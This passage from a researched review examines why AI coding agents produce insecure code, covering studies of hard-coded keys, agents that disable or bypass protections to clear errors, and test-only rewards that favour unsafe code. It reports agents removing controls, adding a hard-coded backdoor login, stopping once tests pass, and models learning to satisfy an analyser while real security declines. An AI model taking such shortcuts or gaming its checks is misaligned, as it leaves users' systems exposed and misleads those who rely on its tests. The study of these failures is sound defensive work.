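| Functionality | A further feature that a secure program could also provide | 82–86% |
| Implementation | Simpler, faster or lighter code with the same features | 56–61% |
| Trade-off | Flexibility or convenience at the expense of protection | 92–98% |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary requests lead to insecure code. Li and colleagues attacked only tasks that the model had first solved securely, between 37 and 55 of the 75. A second model identified what made the insecure version convenient and wrote requirements that called for that convenience. It had up to three rounds, and one success was enough for the attack to count as successful. In the first round, requirements for extra functionality succeeded about half the time.

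Many requirements also worked only on the model for which the researchers developed them. Implementation requirements that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the other models in only 5% to 16% of cases. An everyday request for simpler code would probably do much less harm than the table suggests. To measure that harm, researchers would also need to compare such requests with ones that have neutral additions, because any change in wording can alter a model's code.

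The trade-off figures are the weakest evidence of neglect, although they look the most dramatic. The requirements were designed so that no program could meet them in full and keep the original protection. A model that complied chose convenience over security, but the request called for that choice. The same limitation applies to the study's most striking result, in which the models first solved 93.3% of the cryptographic tasks securely, but none of those solutions stayed secure after trade-off requirements were added. The results for extra functionality are better evidence that a visible goal can displace an unstated one, because those requirements had to have a secure solution.

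### Older agents setting up software

Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, tested agents running on five models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4 Sonnet, on 93 software installation and configuration tasks in the OpenHands harness. About 21% of the runs contained at least one insecure action. The true share was probably higher, because the model that classified the actions missed about four in ten insecure ones when checked against human labels.

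One of the study's categories covers cases where an agent disabled a protection, such as a database login, to get around an obstacle. It accounted for only four of Claude 4 Sonnet's 73 insecure actions. Another ten gave too many users access to a file or folder, which is a common way to clear a permission error. Even if all ten were responses to errors, obstacles would explain about a fifth of the total. For every model, more than half of the insecure actions exposed sensitive information, for example by putting a password in a script.

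Insecure runs were less likely to complete the task. With GPT-4.1, 31% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Agents that struggle may take insecure shortcuts, but a difficult task could also cause both the insecure actions and the failure. In 57% of insecure runs, the first insecure action came in the second half. Kozak and colleagues suggest that models focus less on security as a task goes on, but with only 94 insecure runs, the pattern could easily be chance.

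When the harness explained why an action was insecure and suggested a correction, the agents fixed 70% of these actions on average. After a general reminder, they fixed about 65%. GPT-4.1 corrected nearly all of its insecure actions and Claude 4 Sonnet about half.

### Deadlines and human programmers

Programmers often blame deadlines for insecure code. In *An Empirical Study on Developing Secure Mobile Health Apps* (2020), 67% of the respondents agreed that deadlines push developers to compromise on security. Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed professional developers for *Software security in practice*. When time was short, the developers preferred to put their main tasks first. One said that a bad security decision would bring less blame than one that caused an ordinary bug. An agent whose tests cover only features has much the same incentive.

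Deadlines play a smaller role in surveys by security vendors. *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds*, in Infosecurity Magazine, covers a 2026 Checkmarx survey of chief information security officers. Three quarters said their organisation had knowingly released vulnerable code, and 27% gave a deadline as the reason. Another 27% said they had discovered the flaw only after release, which is hard to reconcile with releasing it knowingly. Security Magazine reported on a vendor's 2022 survey of 1,200 developers, in which 36% named deadlines as a main reason for vulnerabilities in their code and 33% didn't know what made their code vulnerable.

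All of this evidence is opinion, and people find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit they lack knowledge. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on time pressure. Mantyla, Petersen and colleagues (2014) found that it made 54 people more efficient at writing tests and reviewing requirements. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of 102 papers, concluded that the effects depend partly on what people know. None of these studies varied a deadline and then measured the security of the code.

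### How much insecurity pressure explains

Fixes that removed or bypassed a control account for 8.4% of the flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues, and about 10% of those with high or critical severity. Of the eight patterns, this one best fits Jiang and Tang's definition of pressure. Demo designs make up the rest of the 23.1%. These can arise without an obstacle, because the agent aims from the start for something that only has to appear finished.

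The share could be larger in established software. The audited applications were new and had few controls for an agent to remove, whereas a company's older project may have access checks and certificate rules that regularly cause errors. But agents also write plenty of insecure code when no control is in their way. On LSCBench, for example, they mostly had to fill in missing code, with no existing control to remove.

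Blocked features therefore cause some insecure code, but a low standard for finished work seems to matter more. An agent that stops as soon as the feature works may never have met an obstacle, and the request for code "ready for production" shows how often such an agent could have done better. Being able to hand over the task helps an agent that is stuck, but one that stops too early needs a stricter definition of "done".

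## Passwords and keys written into the source code

A program that lacks a password or key often can't run, and the quickest fix is to write one into the code. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, one agent got past a failing login service by adding a second login with credentials written into the program. Human programmers have also published hundreds of thousands of working keys by writing them into their code.

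### One missing key

Suppose the agent has written the safe order lookup, which reads the payment key from the server's settings. The test machine has no such setting, so Python stops with an error that names `PAYMENT_KEY`. The agent can now stop and ask the shop owner for a key, or it can settle on one of these lines:

```python
key = os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]                       # the original line
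key = os.environ.get("PAYMENT_KEY", "live_key_93bf")  # a default value
key = "live_key_93bf"                                 # a pasted key
```

| What the agent does | Tests on a machine with no key set | Live shop, if nobody sets the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | Not yet passed | The owner knows that the program needs a key |
| Keeps the original line | Fail | The lookup stops with an error naming the setting |
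| Adds a working key as the default | Pass | The lookup works, using the key in the code |
| Pastes the key | Pass | The lookup works, using the key in the code |

Without outside help, only the two unsafe choices pass, and agents seldom ask for help. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents such as Claude Code, the agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. That figure covers all turns, so it doesn't measure how often agents ask when a key is missing.

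An agent can't invent a working payment key, so it has to find one in the user's request, a settings file or elsewhere in the project. The harness may include any of these in the model's context. The agent can also pass the tests safely by replacing the payment service with a stand-in that accepts any key and setting a dummy key only on the test machine. The live program then still stops if its key is missing. This takes more work than pasting a key into the source code, and the test result is the same.

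### Why a default value is no safer

The line with the default still puts the payment key in the code, though it looks like good practice because it reads the server's settings first. Setting the proper key on the live server later doesn't help, since the old key works until somebody cancels it.

Some secrets don't come from another company, and for those an agent can make up a default that works. One example is the secret a website uses to sign login tokens. After Ada Park logs in, the server sends her browser a token, a short text such as `user=ada` with a signature:

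`signature = HMAC(secret, text)`

HMAC is a function whose result nobody can feasibly calculate without the secret. When the browser sends the token back, the server repeats the calculation and accepts the token if the signatures match. A test that logs in and opens the account page passes with any secret, even `dev-secret`, because the same program signs and checks the token. An attacker who knows the secret can write `user=owner`, calculate the signature and log in as the shop's owner without a password.

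The default secret does no harm if the shop owner sets a strong one on the live server, because the program then never uses the default. But the default also prevents the error that a missing setting would otherwise produce, so the owner may never learn that the secret needs to be set. A comment such as "replace in production" doesn't stop the program from using the default.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which all three agents left default signing secrets in the source code of a browser game. DryRun Security, a company that sells code review, ran the test. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each built the game and a family contacts app from ordinary product descriptions that didn't mention security, and DryRun's own tool scanned every change. For every agent, the step that added player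 logins and saved games produced the largest cluster of problems, including the signing secrets. Three versions of one game are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, although models from three different companies all made it.

An attacker may be able to guess a hard-coded secret without seeing the code. *Secrets in AI Generated Code*, from the security vendor Endor Labs, attributes hard-coded secrets partly to training on public code that contains them, and adds that many models reuse the same placeholders. If so, an attacker could open an ordinary account on a site, take the token the site issues and calculate its signature with each secret on a short list until one matches. Endor Labs gives no count of this reuse there, so the size of the risk is unclear.

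A model could also reuse a real credential that it memorised in training. A memorised signing secret passes tests as well as any other. A memorised payment key is a less useful shortcut, because it gives access to the wrong account and the order lookup would probably fail its test.

### Keys that people publish

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large study of the problem, searched public projects on GitHub for keys with a recognisable format. Amazon's access keys, for example, begin with `AKIA` and many Google keys with `AIza`. The study monitored new files for nearly six months from October 2017 and also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million projects.

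Researchers found 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 projects. The main causes seemed to be files of cryptographic keys that people had uploaded and service keys written directly into source code. The count leaves out passwords, which have no fixed format, so the true number was higher.

Only about 12% of the secrets disappeared within a day and 19% within 16 days. In the projects that still existed, Meli and colleagues found no owner who had also removed the secret from the version history, where anyone could still read it. An attacker could have found the secrets much sooner, because new files typically appeared in GitHub's search results 20 seconds after their owners uploaded them.

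Programmers who leaked keys had about as much experience on GitHub as a random sample of programmers there. This suggests that beginners aren't the main source of leaks, although activity on GitHub is a poor measure of what someone knows about security.

*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 109 programmers, 33 of whom had experienced a leaked secret. Yet 60 named a way of keeping secrets out of the code, such as reading them from the server's settings, so safe methods were widely known.

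The researchers also interviewed 14 programmers who had been through a leak, and all of them described secrets written into source code or configuration files. Some leaks came from new team members who didn't know the consequences, and others happened when somebody uploaded a settings file by mistake. Almost all of the programmers complained about the time and money it takes to adopt a tool for managing secrets. Some said that colleagues bypass such tools when they slow down the work. This is the closest evidence in the interviews to pressure to finish, and it relies on people's memories of their own mistakes.

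A leaked key can remain useful to attackers for years. Krause and colleagues report that Toyota's code exposed a key on GitHub in 2017 that gave access to 296,019 customers' accounts, and that Toyota took more than five years to cancel it. Private projects are not a safe place for keys either. Biringa and Kul (2025) report in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* that attackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016 after finding a login in a private area of GitHub.

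### How scanners confuse live keys with placeholders

A string that looks like a key may be a live credential, an expired one, a test key that needs no protection, or a placeholder such as `your-api-key-here`. Scanners classify it mostly by the string itself and the text around it, so the result is uncertain.

Fixed formats make this fairly easy. A string that begins with `AKIA` and has the right length is rarely anything else. For other secrets, many scanners measure how random the string looks, using its entropy:

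`H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)`

Here `p(x)` is the share of the string's characters that are `x`. A string that repeats a single character scores 0, and one with 20 different characters scores 4.3. The password `changeme` scores only 2.75 because it is short and repeats a letter. A scanner with a high threshold therefore misses weak but working passwords, while one with a lower threshold falsely flags file names and harmless identifiers. Biringa and Kul add that pattern-based scanners can fail when a credential differs only slightly from the expected format.

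To remove placeholders, Meli and colleagues discarded any string with unusual entropy for its type, a common word of at least five letters, or a run of four characters such as `XXXX` or `ABCD`. About 99% of the strings passed. Some correctly formed keys don't need protecting, because programmers publish them on purpose so that others can run a test. After reviewing 240 candidates by hand, the researchers estimated that 94% of the service keys and 76% of the private cryptographic keys in their collection were sensitive.

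The same filters work badly on default values. `dev-secret` is a placeholder in a tutorial, but it is a live credential on any website that runs with it. No scanner can tell which it is from the string alone, because that depends on whether the live server overrides the default. A scanner that discards everything resembling a dummy value will tend to miss these defaults. People find such cases hard too. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) lists, among programmers' questions, whether outsiders could exploit a Google key or a test credential left in a project.

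Trying the key with the company that issued it is a much clearer test, but it only works for keys to an outside service. Meli and colleagues decided against it because using a stranger's key could have cost its owner money.

### Who puts live keys into agents' changes

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, separated live keys from text that only looks like them. They examined 4,022 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of a project, from five agents including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Two language models searched the added lines in files where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as build settings and shell scripts.

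The models flagged something in 38.9% of the pull requests, but most of the findings, such as software downloads without a fixed version, were unrelated to secrets. They flagged 294 possible hard-coded secrets. The study labelled 272 of these valid, but only 74 were genuine, live credentials. People had added 50 of the 74, and agents had added 24.

The search therefore found that agents had added live credentials to at most 0.6% of the pull requests. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the models missed about 22% of the problems in a human-labelled sample. The search also left out most ordinary source code, where a default signing secret would usually be.

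People added two thirds of the live keys in changes generated by agents. One likely reason is that people have the keys. An agent that has never seen a working key can write only a placeholder or a made-up value, and its owner may replace it with the real one to get the program running. If so, the agent still contributed to the leak by writing the code that holds the key. Sakib and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

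Reviewers and automatic checks missed 60 of the 74 credentials before the changes were accepted into the projects. This is a poor result for projects that rely on review to catch credentials that an agent or its user leaves in the code.

### AI-assisted commits in 2025

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in large numbers, but few others scan all public commits there. The total is much larger than the 2019 study's, but the two aren't comparable because GitGuardian looks for many more types of secret, including passwords.

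GitGuardian also separately measured commits that name Claude Code as a co-author. Over the year, 3.2% of them contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code rose to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human rate. The yearly figure is higher than even the August peak, which an average of the monthly rates couldn't be, so GitGuardian must have counted the two differently. The decline late in the year is more useful for judging newer models.

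GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the rate had started to decline before then. A better model may explain part of the fall, but commit size also matters. From April, commits made with Claude Code contained about twice as many lines as others, so they would contain about twice as many secrets even if the rate per line were the same. The difference in size had largely gone by the end of the year.

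These figures also don't show whether Claude Code or the person using it wrote the secret. A co-authored commit is one that a person made with Claude Code's help, so the person could have pasted the key. GitGuardian blames "people under time pressure making local decisions in complex systems", but it didn't measure time pressure.

Some hard-coded secrets come from following setup instructions. Popular guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, tell users to put the key directly into a configuration file. When a person or an agent does this, the connection works, but the key is now hard-coded. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the protocol, and 2,117 of them still worked when it checked.

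Tony and colleagues found that hard-coded passwords were among the four main types of flaw in code that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote without tools or a project. Those models are too old to show how often current agents make the same mistake.

### Leaks through agent skills

Agents also run code that other people have packaged. A skill is a set of plain-language instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability, such as using a particular online service. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on one marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for secrets, ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials in an isolated environment, and had three reviewers judge the results.

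Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 83 were malicious and the rest leaked through carelessness. Only 107 skills contained a hard-coded credential. One of them held a company's secret, protected only by Base64 encoding.

Careless skills leaked secrets mostly by printing them, which accounted for 1,007 of their 1,371 problems. For example, a programmer who wants to see why a connection fails adds a line that prints the key, then forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the key would appear only on the programmer's own screen or in a log. But an agent's harness adds whatever a script prints to the text the model reads, so someone who can question the agent may be able to get the key from it. This can happen even when the script correctly reads the key from the settings.

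Chen and colleagues report that 72% of the hard-coded cases showed signs of AI-assisted programming, and conclude that code generators spread the habit. The figure alone doesn't show this, because AI assistance would have made no difference if 72% of all the skills on the marketplace had the same signs.

The owner of a key leaked in a skill has to cancel it, as with a key in any public project, because deleting it from the skill doesn't remove it from existing copies. Some developers deleted their keys after the researchers warned them, but more than 50 independent copies of the affected projects still contained credentials that had been removed from the originals.

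### Whether test rewards teach the habit

None of these studies tests whether training on test results makes a model hard-code more secrets. Endor Labs asserts that models "optimize for code that runs, not code that is secure", but does not compare a model before and after such training. People hard-coded keys long before coding agents existed, and a model could have learned the habit by imitating their code.

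A reward based only on passing functional tests could still strengthen this habit. When a training task needs a key and the test machine has none, a rollout that keeps the original line scores 0, while one that adds a default signing secret scores 1. Training would then make the default more likely. But if the test machine has a dummy key in its settings, both rollouts score 1 and training would favor neither. The effect would depend on how often developers leave such settings out of their training tasks, which none of these sources reports.

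## What a reward for passing tests teaches about security

Sometimes the unsafe version of a program passes the tests more easily than the safe one. A key missing from the test machine is an extreme case of this problem. In such cases, a training reward that depends only on passing functional tests (a test-only reward) should make unsafe code more common.

Most public training tasks for coding agents support little besides rewards for passing tests. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four large collections, from SWE-Gym (2,438 tasks) to SWE-smith (about 50,000), whose tests mainly check whether the agent fixed a bug. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that let agents learn without retraining, by revising their own notes and instructions, also aim at task success, so a vulnerability rarely counts as a failure.

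### How a group of attempts changes the model

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques, gives the formula for the advantage of attempt `i`, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

`A[i] = (r[i] − mean(r)) / std(r)`

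Here `r[i]` is the attempt's reward, and `mean(r)` and `std(r)` are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the model writes the shop's order lookup eight times, the group size that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use in *SecureVibe*, a training method for coding agents. If four attempts pass the tests, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

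| Attempts | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Unsafe, passes | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Fails | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Each passing attempt gets the same +1, so training reinforces the unsafe pattern three times as often as the safe one. The advantage also applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, so `verify=False` gets as much credit as the line that finds the order, even if the attempt would have passed without that setting.

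The failures matter too, because training favours whichever version passes at the higher rate. If two of the four failures were safe and two unsafe, the safe attempts' advantages add up to −1 and the unsafe attempts' to +1, so the model moves towards unsafe code. If all four were unsafe, the totals are +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, so training favours the safe version even though most of the passing attempts were unsafe.

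*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on `q`, the share of the group that passes. A passing attempt's advantage is `√((1 − q)/q)`, which is 1 when half the group passes and about 2.6 when only one attempt in eight does. If the only attempt to pass a hard task had switched off a protection, training would reinforce that attempt especially strongly.

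If all eight attempts pass, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of GRPO. A test-only reward therefore does not directly change the code the model writes for tasks it always gets working, however unsafe that code is.

### Which version survives selection

A simpler model of training shows how a small difference can build up. Suppose a share `s` of attempts is safe, safe attempts pass at rate `a`, and unsafe attempts pass at rate `b`. The safe share among the passing attempts is:

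`s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)`

Suppose half of a model's attempts are safe, and 60% of the safe attempts and 90% of the unsafe ones pass the tests. Then 40% of the passing attempts are safe. If developers train the model on only those attempts until it writes safe code 40% of the time, the next round starts from 40%. Each round multiplies the ratio of safe to unsafe code by `a/b`, the safe pass rate divided by the unsafe pass rate, which is two thirds here. The safe share falls to 31% after the second round, 23% after the third, 16% after the fourth and 12% after the fifth.

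This calculation assumes that there are only two versions of the code with fixed pass rates, and that nothing else in training affects the choice between them. Real training is more gradual. GRPO also learns from failures, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. Training still pushes in the same direction, because the sum of the safe attempts' advantages in a group is proportional to `s(1 − s)(a − b)`.

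If `a` equals `b`, the safe share changes only by chance. The reward does no harm, but it also doesn't fix a model that already writes mostly unsafe code. If `a` is higher than `b`, a test-only reward improves security, even if nobody intended it to. A customer named O'Reilly in the shop's test data would have this effect, because the apostrophe breaks the unsafe query. If that cut the unsafe version's pass rate from 90% to 30%, the safe share would rise from 50% to 97% in five rounds.

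Safe code can pass tests less often because it has more parts that can go wrong. A safe database query needs a list of values that matches its placeholders, and a certificate check needs a valid certificate on the test server. If a model learns to handle these parts reliably, its safe code will pass as often as its unsafe code. Training would then stop selecting against safe code, but the share of safe code would not return to its earlier level.

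### One model, three rewards

Finding out whether this happens in practice requires training a model and testing the security of its code before and after. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, using versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to test a combined reward called REAL, but they also trained each model on each half of that reward separately.

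They used two sets of security-related Python tasks. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, each requiring a program that looks something up in a database and could contain an SQL injection flaw. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering 17 types of weakness, such as command injection, cross-site scripting and missing access checks. The models wrote a short program for each task, without the tools or existing project that an agent would have.

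The functional reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The second reward, which Yao and colleagues call the quality reward, comes from a static analyser they built. It traces user input through the program and checks whether any of it can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without a safeguard. This reward is 1 if the analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. REAL averages the two rewards, and a program that doesn't run gets −1.

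Yao and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO compares an attempt's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, instead of with the group average that GRPO uses. In both methods, an unsafe program that passes the tests gets the same functional reward as a safe one.

The next table shows the results before and after training on the functional reward alone. "Secure" is the share of all programs in which the analyser found no flaw, whether or not the program worked.

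| Tasks and model size | Working | Secure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 20% → 2% |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 27% → 6% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 59% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 4% → 9% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 11% → 21% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 11% → 29% |

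On SafeSQL, security collapsed at every model size. Before training, the 7B model wrote working programs for 55 of the 85 test tasks, and 50 of those programs were secure. After training, it wrote 74 working programs, a clear improvement if judged only by the functional tests, but only three of them were secure.

On SecCodePLT+, the share of secure programs also fell at every size, but the larger models lost only four to five percentage points. Because far more of their programs worked, the share that both worked and were secure rose. For the 7B model, 18 of 49 working programs were secure before training and 47 of 128 afterwards, or 37% both times. For the smallest model, the secure share of working programs fell from 29% to 12%.

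Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a third set of tasks, where the quality reward was for maintainability, such as whether a program declares the types of its data. With the functional reward alone, the 7B model's rate of working programs rose from 59% to 67%, while the share that met the maintainability standard barely changed, from 16% to 15%. Training can therefore leave a quality that the tests don't measure nearly unchanged, as the selection formula allows.

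### Why SQL injection got so much worse

Yao and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of security tasks gave such different results. But their percentages let us calculate how often the 7B model's secure programs worked and how often its insecure ones did, which gives a rough check on the selection formula.

| 7B model | Secure programs that worked | Insecure programs that worked |
|---|---|---|
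| SecCodePLT+, before training | 18 of 64 (28%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |
| SecCodePLT+, after | 47 of 57 (82%) | 81 of 107 (76%) |
| SafeSQL, before training | 50 of 75 (67%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| SafeSQL, after | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 of 80 (89%) |

On SecCodePLT+, secure and insecure programs worked about equally often before and after training. The formula predicts little change in that case, which matches the result.

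On SafeSQL, the formula seems to fail. The untrained model's secure programs worked more often than its insecure ones, so selection should have made its code safer. But the model wrote only ten insecure programs, so their 50% pass rate is very uncertain. These rates also average over different tasks. If the model wrote insecure queries mainly for the hardest tasks, their overall pass rate would be low even if an insecure query was the easier way to solve each one. The two smaller models, which wrote more insecure programs before training, fit the formula better. Their insecure programs worked more often than their secure ones, at 46% against 37% for the 0.5B model and 61% against 59% for the 3B model.

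Pass rates also change during training, which the formula ignores. The model may have learned to write correct queries more easily by putting the user's input directly into the query text. For a search with several optional conditions, a program written this way can add each condition to the end of the query, while a safe program also has to keep a separate list of values in the right order.

The mix of tasks probably matters too. Every SafeSQL task involves the same choice between a safe and an unsafe query, so if something favours the unsafe query in some tasks, the model can learn to write it in all of them. SecCodePLT+ has only about 39 training tasks for each type of weakness, and the defences differ, so a shortcut learned for file names, for example, is little use for a missing access check. Researchers could test this explanation by training on SQL tasks mixed with many others and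 seeing whether the collapse shrinks.

Yao and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't say how much it varies between repeated training runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the SafeSQL results, though, since models that started at 46%, 54% and 88% all ended between 5% and 8%.

### Rewarding only the absence of flaws

The opposite mistake is to reward security and ignore whether the program works. In early runs on another dataset, PurpleLLaMA, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to submit files that were empty or contained only comments. Liu and colleagues had the same problem, and changed their reward so that an answer to a secure-coding task earned full marks only if it contained code.

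In the main experiment, the quality reward alone had a milder effect. All 85 of the 7B model's SafeSQL programs passed the analyser, and 64% of them worked, compared with 65% before training. On SecCodePLT+, the smaller models wrote about half as many working programs after training, while the 7B model wrote a few more.

With both rewards, the models learned to do both things:

| 7B model, after training | SafeSQL: working | SafeSQL: working and secure | SecCodePLT+: working | SecCodePLT+: working and secure |
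|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional reward only | 87% | 4% | 78% | 29% |
| Quality reward only | 64% | 64% | 34% | 29% |
| Both (REAL) | 86% | 86% | 76% | 62% |

With the quality reward added, the 7B model produced one fewer working program out of 74 on SafeSQL and four fewer out of 128 on SecCodePLT+, so it was well able to write safe versions. It wrote unsafe queries after functional training because nothing in the reward favoured safe ones. This is the best evidence in the study that the reward caused the collapse.

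Yao and colleagues also followed the 0.5B model through training with both rewards on one SafeSQL task. At first, the model's program put the user's input directly into the query and used "and" where the request had "or". Next, the model switched to placeholders but still got the conditions wrong. By the end, the query was safe and correct. The model learned the safe form first here, probably because a choice between two ways of writing a query is easier to learn than the logic of each new request.

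The 7B model did worse when trained on examples than when trained with REAL. After it learned to imitate safe reference solutions to the SecCodePLT+ tasks, 87% of its programs worked, and 46% were both working and secure. Only 32% were both when the reward came from the datasets' own security tests instead of the analyser. But all of these models were scored with the analyser, and only REAL had used its results in training, so the comparison favours REAL.

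### How far to trust the analyser

Yao and colleagues designed their analyser to miss as few flaws as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. It uses rules of thumb to recognise safeguards, so it may reject a program that makes its input safe in an unusual way. Some of the programs it flagged as insecure after functional training may therefore have been harmless. But false alarms can't easily explain the whole drop on SafeSQL, because 88% of the 7B model's programs had passed the same analyser before training.

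REAL's perfect score on SafeSQL deserves more doubt because REAL, unlike the functional reward, trained the model to satisfy the analyser. A model could learn to write code that the analyser approves without removing every flaw. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained 3B and 7B models from the same family with REAL's analyser and judged them with hidden tests of function and security. The 3B model's results on the hidden tests eventually declined while its training reward kept rising.

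That experiment gives good reason to distrust high security scores after training on an analyser. But it had no model trained on functional tests alone, so it doesn't show how much a test-only reward reduces security. Repeating REAL's functional-only training and running real attacks on the finished programs would measure that reduction.

Analysers also vary widely. Yao and colleagues built their own after finding that CodeQL, a widely used one, worked poorly on SecCodePLT+. When Le and colleagues tried CodeQL on CWEval programs whose security they already knew, it caught only 34% of the insecure programs and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

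### Other comparisons before and after training

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) report a result that at first seems to contradict REAL. They trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO on requests chosen to invite vulnerabilities. When they left out the security part of the reward, reinforcement learning did not make the model's code less secure. The code was secure 47.6% of the time before training and 48.1% after.

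But the remaining reward favoured answers in the right format and about as long as the model's earlier answer to the same request, and it involved no tests. Unsafe programs had no advantage under that reward, so the selection formula roughly predicts their result. Their experiment suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't harm security by itself, and that the harm on SafeSQL came from what the reward favoured.

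Some training tasks offer no choice between safe and unsafe code. In *SecureCodeRL*, a pilot study, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems, in which a program reads numbers and prints an answer. The static analyser Bandit found no flaws in the model's programs for 20 test problems, before or after reinforcement learning. The reward included a security term, but it had nothing to penalise. Twenty problems is a very small sample, though between 96% and 99.7% of three larger models' programs for similar problems were also clean. Training mainly on contest problems may therefore leave a model's security habits, good or bad, largely unchanged.

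Wang, Peng and colleagues trained a much larger model, Qwen 3.5 35B, as an agent that works on whole projects. They first trained it to imitate successful examples, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for code that passed both functional and security tests and 0.5 for code that passed only the functional ones. They tested two starting points on two benchmarks, and the joint pass rate rose in all four cases, by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

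Most of those gains are small compared with the differences between repeated runs. In one case, imitation and reinforcement learning together raised the share of working solutions from 58% to 64%. The share that was both working and secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3% after imitation, then rose to 12.7% after reinforcement learning. So even when the reward includes security tests, security may not improve as much as functionality. There was no version of this training that rewarded only functionality, which would have been the closest equivalent of the REAL experiment for a modern agent.

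Comparisons between different models give weaker evidence. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce vulnerable code about as often as standard models. Developers usually train reasoning models much more on problems with checkable answers. If such training always damaged security as badly as it did on SafeSQL, these models should be clearly worse. But reasoning models are also good at avoiding flaws when told to, which could offset some of the damage.

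### What this implies for today's agents

The companies behind the leading agents have not published how secure their models' code is before and after training on test results. Their training also differs from REAL's in ways that could matter. Their models are far larger, train on varied projects instead of a few hundred similar tasks, and go through other stages of training that could reverse any loss of security.

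Model size doesn't clearly predict how much security a model loses. The 3B and 7B models lost much less than the 0.5B model on SecCodePLT+, but the largest model lost the most on SafeSQL because it started out the most secure.

Current models don't show the SafeSQL collapse, since they usually write safe SQL queries in Veracode's short tasks. Guo and colleagues tested agents running the open model Qwen3.6 on SeCodePLT, the benchmark behind SecCodePLT+, and found that 80% to 82% of their working code passed the security tests. The figure for REAL's untrained 7B model was 37%, but that came from an analyser, which is probably stricter than the security tests. On SusVibes, the secure share of working code from Claude models rose over several generations.

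These results rule out a general collapse in security, but not a smaller effect or damage to particular defences. A model might have become even safer if its training had rewarded security, and developers may have added data or rewards that counteract the harm. Most models still fail Veracode's log injection tasks, but without an earlier checkpoint, nobody outside the companies can tell whether training on tests contributed to that.

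Rewarding an agent only for passing tests may also influence when it stops. Once the tests pass, further work on security can't raise the reward, and a change that breaks a test can lower it. Wang, Peng and colleagues compared Qwen 3.5 35B with GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes tasks for which both wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, those in which it had addressed the specific risk were secure more often.

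A test-only reward would be expected to teach a model to stop early, but these two finished models were trained differently, and Qwen may know less about security. The REAL experiment can't show whether the reward causes early stopping either, because its models wrote each program in a single answer and never had to decide when to stop. It also doesn't rule out a less direct effect, in which a model that learns to cheat on tests becomes careless about security too.

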